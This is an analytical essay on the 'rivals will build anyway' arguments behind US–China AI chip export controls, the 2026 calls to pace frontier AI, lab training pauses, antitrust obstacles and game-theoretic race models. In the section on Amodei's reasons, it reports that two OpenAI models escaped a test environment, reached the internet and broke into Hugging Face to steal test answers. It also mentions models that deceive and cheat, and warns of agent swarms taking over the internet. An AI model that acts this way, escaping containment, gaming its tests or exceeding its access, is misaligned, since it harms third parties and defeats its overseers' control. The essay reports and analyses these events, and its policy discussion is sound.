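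Congressional leaders want to go further. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that they plan to attach the AI Overwatch Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia and its competitor AMD had lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip measures, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Congress had not voted on the package by 5 December.

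Trump was less enthusiastic. He said of Huang that "we have to let him get back to business" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*). Two days later, Huang told Scott's committee that American companies should be free to sell older technology abroad if the government permits it. Katie Britt, a Republican senator, called this "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

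### Whether Huawei could replace Nvidia

Huang's version of claim 1 is only partly true so far. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow as that percentage falls. If Nvidia's output tripled in 2027, for example, Huawei's would grow by half. But Huawei is far from able to supply everything that Chinese labs want.

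The total gap between the countries is smaller than the gap between those two companies because China also has American chips. Epoch AI's figures put the ratio of American to Chinese computing capacity at about 7 to 1. A study that Anthropic cites puts it at about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its restrictions. Anthropic selected the studies it cites to support its own policy, but Epoch's figures also show the United States ahead.

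Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared a Huawei system of 384 chips with an Nvidia system of 72 Blackwell chips. The Huawei system was about 1.7 times as fast, though each of its chips was less than a third as fast as a Blackwell, and the system used about four times as much electricity. China has plenty of cheap power, so the extra electricity matters less than it would elsewhere. Making enough chips is a harder problem. Chinese factories lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and China cannot yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

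Huawei's production capacity affects claim 3 more than either side tends to acknowledge. Suppose Chinese labs want 100 units of computing power a year and Huawei can make only 20. If Nvidia sells them 50, they have 70, and Huawei still sells everything it makes. The sale adds to Chinese computing power without taking business from Huawei. If Huawei could make all 100, the labs might buy 50 from each company, and Nvidia's sale would replace 50 units that Huawei could have sold.

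China looks much more like the case where Huawei can make only 20. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the impact of getting controlled American chips "huge, really huge". The executive also dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Anthropic uses this to defend controls, but it is also direct evidence against Huang, who needs imports to hold Huawei back. (It is one executive, chosen by a company with a side in the argument.)

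Other Chinese labs have made the same complaint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. According to Anthropic, executives at top Chinese labs also worry that a shortage of computing power will leave China further behind. Labs might exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak model or to persuade Beijing to allow imports. But public complaints that the controls are hurting them also give Washington a reason to keep the controls, which makes the complaints more credible than official statements that the controls are futile.

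Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. A company that can count on Chinese customers can borrow to build factories, and its customers will write software for its chips and train engineers to use them. By the time Huawei can make 100 units, Nvidia may be unable to win back the Chinese market. When ChinaTalk put Nvidia's argument to Amodei, he said it was probably right over 10 to 15 years. But he thought the contest over AI would be decided by 2030 at the latest, and he called 15 years "almost irrelevant".

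### Smuggled and rented chips

Huang told the Senate he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers. He said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He also denied that Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation by Congress, had sent chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). The Justice Department said it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

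The scale of the smuggling matters more to the policy than its existence, which Amodei had expected. He argued in January 2025 that traders could hide $1 billion of business but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone the $100 billion that might buy millions of chips. He cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. Some were H800s and H20s that it could have bought legally, and others were H100s that must have been smuggled.

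American prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At the price per chip implied by DeepSeek's stock of chips, that sum would buy at most 125,000 chips, and fewer once the rest of each server is paid for. This is far short of a million, but it involves only one alleged scheme and is well above the number Amodei thought easy to hide.

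Smuggling is evidence for both sides. It shows that American chips reach China despite the controls, but Chinese buyers would have little reason to pay extra and risk prosecution for smuggled chips if Huawei could sell them enough chips of similar quality.

Chinese companies have found it easier to rent advanced American chips than to buy them. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, train their main models on export-controlled American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Amodei told ChinaTalk he was less worried about renting than about sales, because an American government could cut off a rented chip at once, while a chip in China can train "model after model". By that reasoning, licensing H200 sales was more dangerous than allowing rentals, yet the government kept offering the licences while it restricted renting.

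The November rule may be hard to enforce. It applies only when a seller knows how the chips will be used, and Huang testified that knowing the end users is "a real problem" because they aren't his customers. Nvidia has developed software that helps identify and locate chips, but Huang said not every customer or country would accept it. Chinese companies could also rent smaller amounts of computing power at many unconnected sites, which would be enough to answer users' questions but poorly suited to training one large model. It is too early to measure the rule's effect because the 90 days for existing data centres run until February 2027.

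Triolo doubts that renting helps the Chinese military at all, because no government would put secret data on computers in another country. He also describes China's leading AI companies as civilian, with few or no military ties. But a lab can train a model abroad on data that isn't secret and bring it back to China. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate groups of drones and help with cyberattacks.

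### What would have happened anyway

Critics say the controls have sped up the technology they were supposed to slow down. Triolo writes that even Eric Schmidt, who had urged Washington to compete harder, has more or less admitted this. To test the claim, we have to estimate what China would have done without the controls, and the answer differs for models and chips.

On models, Amodei replies that the controls didn't leave DeepSeek short enough of chips to explain its efficiency. It had perhaps a third to half as many chips as a major American lab, and its models were getting cheaper at about the same rate as the rest of the industry's. This is a reasonable answer to people who credit the controls with DeepSeek's success. But it also implies that the controls had not yet slowed DeepSeek very much, so in early 2025 their main benefit was still only predicted.

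China's effort to make its own chips began long before October 2022. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014 and launched its industrial strategy, Made in China 2025, the following year. The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and in 2020 cut it off from the Taiwanese factories that made its best chips. Huawei therefore had a strong reason to find Chinese suppliers before the AI controls existed, though largely because of these earlier American restrictions.

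The 2022 controls then both helped and hindered Huawei. Restricting Nvidia's chips gave Huawei customers who would have preferred to buy American, but restricting chip-making machines limited how many chips it could make for them. Anthropic says there is little evidence that China's efforts will challenge American leadership. Huawei's low output supports this for now, but it doesn't show whether output would have been higher or lower without the controls. The limits on machines have probably mattered more so far, and the extra customers will probably matter more later if China learns to make the machines.

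Selling chips may not preserve the Chinese market either. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Beijing discouraged companies from buying them. In October 2025, Huang said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. American controls caused much of this fall, but a government that wants self-sufficiency can turn customers away from Nvidia even when Washington allows sales. If Beijing allows imports only until Huawei is ready, American sales will fill the shortage without preventing what Huang fears.

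Triolo also blames the controls for harms outside China. He estimates that they will cost American and allied chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, which leaves less for research, and notes that China has retaliated by restricting critical minerals. The controls don't fully explain the retaliation, since China announced its limits on seven rare earths in April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs. Triolo worries most that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to AGI, a fear Werner shares.

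### Ding's objection about time

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized Anthropic's paper two weeks after it came out. His ChinAI essay, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, questions seven of the paper's assumptions, the most important of which concern speed. He points out that Amodei's 2025 essay expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, whereas the new paper is about 2028, and jokes that AGI is always two years away. He also argues that even a powerful new technology takes a long time to change an economy or an army, a pattern he found in more than ten general-purpose technologies. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and supply.

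Anthropic claims instead that a government could put a new AI capability into the field "in weeks, not years". The paper's one good example of fast adoption is the Firefox browser, whose makers used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. But fixing software is one of the easiest uses of AI to adopt, because the model can do most of the work without anyone buying equipment or retraining staff. A reader of Ding's essay replied that Ding barely considers the possibility of very rapid improvement. Ding does consider AI that builds better AI, but he answers with an OpenAI experiment in which engineers using AI to write all their code spent their Fridays cleaning up after it, which is weak evidence of what better models will need.

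Much of the dispute between Ding and Amodei comes down to one probability. Suppose that controls do 100 points of good if AI transforms national power before China can make its own advanced chips, and 60 points of harm if it happens afterwards, because by then they have only strengthened Huawei. If *p* is the chance that it happens before, controls are better when

*p* × 100 > (1 − *p*) × 60

which holds whenever *p* is above 37.5%. Amodei would put *p* well above that and Ding well below it. They could agree about Huawei, smuggling and the Chinese government and still want opposite policies.

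Ding also doubts Amodei's prediction that China would make better use of equally good models than the United States would. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate, which suggests that new technology spreads slowly through China's economy. If he is right, losing the lead in models would harm the United States less than Anthropic fears. He objects to presenting only two futures as well, because American and Chinese technology already overlap. For example, the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a Chinese model.

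Both critics think the controls make AI more dangerous by discouraging cooperation. Triolo notes that in 2017 Amodei himself warned that an American race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Amodei told ChinaTalk that he was still worried about a race, and that the worst race would be between equals, because neither government would dare to slow down. He thought a lead would allow the United States to be careful, and Anthropic adds that China would be more willing to negotiate with a country that was well ahead.

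Ding replies that a large lead doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, and that controls could weaken a future agreement that relied on chips to report how they were used. China would be less likely to accept such monitoring if it ran its AI on Huawei's chips. The United States also doesn't have the lead that Amodei wanted. Chinese models are only months behind, so it can't spend six months on safety and still be ahead.

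### Which loss comes first

Prospect theory predicts that people will gamble to avoid a likely loss, but it doesn't determine which policy is the gamble in this dispute, because each company can describe its own policy as the cautious one. For Nvidia, obeying a ban means a certain loss of sales, while selling creates an uncertain danger that falls mostly on other people. In Anthropic's view, selling chips to China would certainly give away part of the American lead, while the help that export controls might give Huawei is uncertain.

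Trump's government has acted on both fears. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, although the chip was the same and officials still wanted to beat China. Their main concern had shifted from Chinese computing power to Huawei's growth. Bargaining may explain the change better than framing, since Washington got a share of the revenue and wanted rare-earth magnets. Triolo had suggested a different bargain, in which the United States would relax controls on chips for running models as part of talks with China about AGI. Trump's government was willing to trade access to those chips but asked for nothing on safety in return. An official who fears losing to China could favor selling the chips, withholding them or bargaining with them, depending on which loss the official puts first.

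## The proposals of 2026 to slow AI development

In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand people who build frontier AI asked the American government to help make it possible to slow down. Their employers had justified building AI on the grounds that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals. The employees still believed this, but now gave it as a reason for a slowdown that would apply to everyone.

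### The July statement

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" was published on 28 July and is reproduced in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They said every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

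The AI workers Nolan (2026) describes did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The article, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy analyst who had talked to many of them and said they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to hold every company to the same rules.

The copy of the list by akrolsmir, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By a count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening, when the statement had been public for less than a day. Musk's xAI was the one conspicuous absence. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026),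 OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording.

The signatories agreed that *r*, the chance that the rival builds if we don't, was high, but they wanted the government to lower it.

How hard that would be depends on what each company would do if it knew its rivals had slowed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the game that Axios names, each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed. Here are some invented scores for one of two equal companies:

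| | Rival slows down | Rival carries on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We slow down | 80 | 20 |
| We carry on | 90 | 40 |

Each company does better by carrying on, whatever its rival does, so both carry on and get 40 each instead of the 80 each they would get if both slowed. Proof that the rival had slowed wouldn't help, because a company would still get 90 by carrying on and only 80 by slowing, so only a penalty for carrying on would change its choice.

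Suppose instead that racing ahead alone is so dangerous that it is worth 60, not 90. A company that knows its rival has slowed will then want to slow too, so good inspections might be enough without penalties. The signatories mostly wrote as if they were in this second game, and Anthropic acted the same way when it dropped its promise to pause alone but kept its conditional promises. Their investors may believe they are in the first game, in which case inspections without penalties would fail.

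### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

In January 2026 Amodei saw no meaningful way to enforce a halt to AI development, but on 12 September he called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement), and he thought this could outrun people's ability to control the systems.

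His other reason was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July. Two of its models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet through an unknown vulnerability, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to steal the answers to a test they were taking. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned swarm of AI agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

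He hadn't supported the pause that an open letter proposed in 2023 because, he said, the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 he thought extra time would be useful, because researchers had models that deceived and cheated.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

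1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

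The third step concerns China, the rival that Amodei called the "toughest dilemma", because he thought American companies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects could overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his view that those projects would then run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and that if they got through those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily.

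Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But in November he said American companies' models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Raschka estimated the lead at about three months by comparing open and closed models. The American lead is too short to provide the time Amodei wants, so most of it would have to come from slowing China as well, by agreement or by denying it chips.

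Bauschard accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei hasn't shown how a lead in models would produce military domination, which also requires factories, energy and trained people. He adds that Amodei expects AI to become hard to control, yet assumes that China's AI would obey the Chinese state. The second objection is only partly right, since Amodei mentions the alignment risks of the Chinese projects first. But it exposes a gap in claim 2. The more likely it is that nobody can control such systems, the less it matters which country builds them, and the weaker the reason for staying ahead.

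*America First* argues that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model, and asks whether the country could therefore set the pace of AI progress alone. If so, it could slow development by more than its present lead. That would work only if Chinese labs slowed too, and nobody knows how much they depend on American models.

### Washington's replies

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. Hassabis also supported the proposal. Musk, Altman and Hassabis, whose fear of one another had helped to start OpenAI and xAI, now agreed, at least in public, that the companies were moving too fast.

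President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent all insisted on keeping America's lead in AI. They disagreed with Amodei less than it seemed, because he had approvingly quoted Bessent on the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, praised Trump's posts about winning. The word "gift" in the title implies that America already owns the lead and would be giving it away.

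Sacks told the labs to go ahead and slow down on their own. He ignored their stated reason for wanting the government's help, but it is fair to ask how much they would give up without that help.

The administration had also held back American models itself. Nolan reports that in the two months before the July statement it had Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Officials who say that the country can't afford to slow down had therefore accepted delays when they saw a security risk. (These delays affected who could use the models. They didn't stop research on the next ones.)

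Other critics suspected Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had also noted the timing in June, when Anthropic published a warning about self-improving AI days after reportedly filing for its share offering. A leading company would gain from a rule that kept every company in its current position. But Amodei's first step burdens Anthropic even if no one follows, and a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would have avoided that.

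### Beijing's replies

Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them. China's commerce ministry dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The reaction is understandable, because the essay invited China to cooperate on slowing down while asking the United States to keep China behind.

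*Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, criticised Amodei's wording as well as his policy. The adviser thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger", and cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The adviser admits that the study didn't test political leaders. If the effect extends to them, Amodei's language made his third step harder.

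Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling China's progress to get a mutual deal. He would bargain with the controls, whereas Amodei wants to keep them while negotiating, which gives China less reason to agree.

Chinese engineers also argue that if they don't build AI, their rivals will. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who expects AI to overtake him at his own speciality within a year. Liu wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, "other companies' models would develop all the same" and end his career. He especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He is one engineer writing about his job, but his reasoning matches that of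 Anthropic's founders, except that in his version Anthropic is the careless rival.

Trump hosted Xi Jinping for a state visit that September. The Center for American Progress had urged the two governments to discuss losing control of AI, and to start talking about pacing, at a dialogue that month with Bessent leading the American side. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits the White House with taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway model for an attack by the other, but it wouldn't limit how fast either side builds AI.

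At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, senior Chinese advisers rejected a slowdown. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, as saying that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, head of a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of development, with strict safety rules like those for airliners.

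This supports claim 1 in one sense, since China evidently won't stop just because American executives ask it to. But in the remarks Faisal reports, neither man argued that China must hurry because the Americans would. Gao also accepted restrictions on systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own objectives. Self-improving AI could well fall into that category, so there may be more room for a narrow agreement on it than for a general slowdown. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, was more worried, and warned that companies might not know beforehand when a model would exceed the limits they had set.

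### What happened when companies stopped

OpenAI had already paused some of its training twice. According to Axios, it announced on 18 August that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error) for two weeks. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). When frontier training resumed, the models no longer had live internet access.

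OpenAI was at the top of Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks before the second pause, in September, and shared the top about seven weeks after it. If even a short stop were ruinous, OpenAI should have fallen behind. Its GPT-6 Astra held the record with 169, and most of the work on that model must have come before the pause, because OpenAI had been about to launch it in early September. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November, and on 17 November Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly drawn level.

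That proves very little. The best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year, or 0.4 points in 11 days and 0.5 in two weeks. Even if OpenAI had stopped all its work during both pauses, we would expect it to lose about one point. The five-point gap that opened and closed in November was much bigger, and came from the timing of two companies' releases. Much of the work on GPT-6.2 may also have been finished before the pauses. GPT-6.2 scored 17 percentage points below Fable 5.2 on tasks from Epoch's own work, but a single comparison in November can't show whether the pauses contributed.

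Altman wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had slowed its internal development "at a real competitive cost". He may be right, since the index covers only some of what customers and researchers care about. A pause of several months would be a better test.

Anthropic's delay is longer. Amodei announced on the same day that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Faisal reports that Anthropic was using the time to secure the model's weights, clean up its training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would amount to about a point and a half on Epoch's index.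 Nobody can measure how far the delay actually sets Anthropic back until the model comes out.

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. This wait could matter more than the six-week delay. If each model needs ten weeks to produce its successor, a two-week wait slows progress by a sixth. If self-improvement cuts the ten weeks to four, the same wait slows progress by a third. The rule therefore restrains a company most when its AI is improving fastest, which is also when Amodei is most worried and when the company will be most tempted to drop the rule.

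Amodei also wants laws. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, lists mandatory testing and a power to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Faisal also lists a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can deploy new capabilities. If the Chinese are three months behind, a 90-day wait would use up the whole lead in publicly available models, although the labs could continue their research during it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei as answering that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

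### Verification and antitrust law

Even an unbiased company whose leaders sincerely wanted to slow down would have trouble coordinating a slowdown with its rivals.

A company would need to know whether its rivals had slowed. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to check this, and he compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some, and he says that a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Evaluators could check a company that lets them in, but inspecting Chinese labs would require an agreement that doesn't exist.

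The evaluators would also need something to measure. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that the two suggested Pachocki's idea of using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A lab could stay under the limit by focusing on reinforcement learning, which makes a model better at tasks without making it much better at predicting text.

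Counting chips has a similar weakness, because an inspector who knew the size of a rival's data centres could still be badly wrong about the rival's progress. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used for training.

Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and an agreement to slow AI looks much like that. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers called the company leaders' public support for a slowdown an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November,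 most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A company avoids this legal risk if it slows down on its own or because a law requires it. But companies can't safely ask each other "will you stop if we stop?", though the answer would tell them *r*. Fear of lawsuits therefore leaves each company unsure what its rivals would do, and it would do so even if nobody had ever described AI as a race.

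### Control as the thing to lose

People who want to slow AI development also warn of a loss. They measure that loss from the control people have today, as racers do from today's lead. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

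The July signatories were more careful and opened with a gain, the "dramatically better future" that AI could help create. Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks AI could wipe out humanity, complained that this framed a dangerous explosive as a good thing that needs a little care. Some signatories left blunter comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI feared that in an international race "no nation will win, and we will all lose together".

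Prospect theory predicts that the two loss frames will push people in opposite directions. People gamble to avoid a likely loss, such as losing a lead, but they usually accept a small, certain loss to avoid an unlikely disaster, unless the disaster seems too improbable to consider. Advocates of pacing therefore need to persuade people to take a small probability seriously, while their opponents need to make losing the lead look like a large loss.

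Nobody seems to have tested these two messages against each other on officials. The closest evidence is Zhang and Dafoe's survey of the American public, in which a warning about war had more effect than an appeal to national advantage.

A warning about lost control deserves the same scrutiny as a warning about China. The Hugging Face incident shows that models can break out and attack a company without being told to, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. Amodei's forecast is at least specific enough to check. His range of 6 to 12 months covers March to September 2027, and evaluators could test models for the ability he described without waiting for an attack.

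## What the cases share and where they differ

In all eight cases, some people argued that a rival would go ahead whatever they did. They were right about some rivals and wrong about others, and even when they were right, their own side did not always build.

| Case | Feared rival | Reference point | Was claim 1 true? | Options dropped | Cost of the choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939–50 | Germany, then the Soviet Union | A world without a German bomb; later, the American atomic monopoly | Germany: no, by mid-1942. Soviet Union: yes | Stopping in 1944; a pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb | Well over 100,000 deaths in Japan; much larger bombs on both sides |
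| Bomber and missile gaps, 1954–61 | Soviet Union | American superiority, or at least parity | Not on the scale forecast: 4 missile launchers in mid-1961, not up to 500 | Hardened shelters for bombers; halting the build-up in 1961 | 1,000 Minuteman missiles; perhaps a part in the Cuban crisis |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Soviet Union | The nuclear arsenal the United States already had | Yes | Keeping germ weapons as a deterrent | A secret Soviet arsenal that NATO could not answer in kind |
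| Founding of AI companies, 2015–23 | Google, then OpenAI and less careful labs | AI in no single company's hands; for Anthropic, a place at the frontier | Partly: others were building, but perhaps more slowly | Working only on smaller models | More competitors and probably faster releases |
| National AI strategies | China for the United States, and the reverse | American predominance; Chinese parity | Chinese labs: yes. A state sprint to superintelligence: little sign of one | Some state regulation | A weaker position for people in China who urge caution |
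| Military AI | China and Russia | The current American lead | Drones: yes. Fully autonomous weapons: unclear | Negotiating a ban; some testing | Fewer checks; up to $54.6 billion requested for 2027 |
| AI chip sales | Huawei, or the Chinese labs that want the chips | Nvidia's market, or America's lead in computing power | Huawei: not yet, for lack of capacity. Chinese labs: yes | Trading chips for talks on AI safety | Lost sales under controls; a smaller lead under sales |
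| Slowing AI, 2026 | Other labs and China | The present lead; for supporters, human control | Other labs: unclear, since some have paused. China: probably | Slowing by more than the American lead | So far, delays of weeks |

Whether claim 1 was true doesn't distinguish the decisions to build from the decision to abstain. The Soviet Union pursued both hydrogen bombs and germ weapons, but Truman built the hydrogen bomb and Nixon gave up germ weapons. Their advisers disagreed more about claim 3 than about the Soviet Union. In 1949 officials were split over whether atomic bombs would deter a hydrogen bomb attack. In 1969 most agencies thought that nuclear weapons already deterred a germ attack.

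In most of these cases, the reference point is a lead that someone held or had just lost. OpenAI's founders are an exception, since they had no lead and feared someone else's.

Several of the dropped options would have made American restraint depend on what the rival did: Fermi and Rabi's pledge, a ban on autonomous weapons, and a trade of chips for safety talks. Proposing such a bargain is also an easy way to learn about *r*, the chance that the rival builds if we don't, but Truman announced the hydrogen bomb programme without proposing one.

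Two of the American efforts also outlasted the threat that had justified them. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany was no longer a rival, and the missile build-up continued after September 1961, when the government knew it was ahead. None of the AI rivalries has ended, so it is too early to tell whether AI efforts will also continue after the threat has passed.

We can't estimate from eight chosen cases how often people misjudge their rivals. In the Cold War cases, claim 1 was settled four times and proved true twice and false twice. Even if those four were a random sample, the true rate of error could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. They aren't, because a false alarm that somebody checked and dropped within a month doesn't become a famous episode. The cases also aren't independent. The Soviet Union is the rival in three of those four, and Altman, Musk and Amodei appear in several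 of the AI cases.

### Racing without bias

A race can start even if everyone involved is well informed and indifferent to how the options are described. Suppose two equal countries must each decide whether to build a powerful AI in haste. The winner gains 100 and the loser loses 100. Hasty building has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs each country 400, whether one of them builds or both do. If neither builds, both score zero. Our expected scores are:

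| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We abstain | 0 | −130 |
| We build | 50 | −40 |

The 50, for example, is the expected value of a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 400. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by building whatever its rival does, yet each ends up with −40 instead of the zero it would get if neither built.

The result assumes that each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice or being able to make a binding promise, and that both agree on the numbers. It also assumes that the prize is worth the risk to a country that builds alone.

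*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a choice of how many precautions to take, rather than a choice between building and abstaining. Each team has a randomly drawn ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

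How far teams cut their precautions depends partly on what they call enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0.5 it is half as bad, compared with winning. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when the widest possible gap in ability is worth as much as dropping every precaution:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
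| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous in these examples, because one of them is more likely to be close behind the leader. Making abilities public also adds danger, because it shows the leader how close its rivals are. When enmity is 1, the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. A team that is ahead by 0.2 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A team that knows nobody's ability can't tell when the race is close, so it cuts its precautions less.

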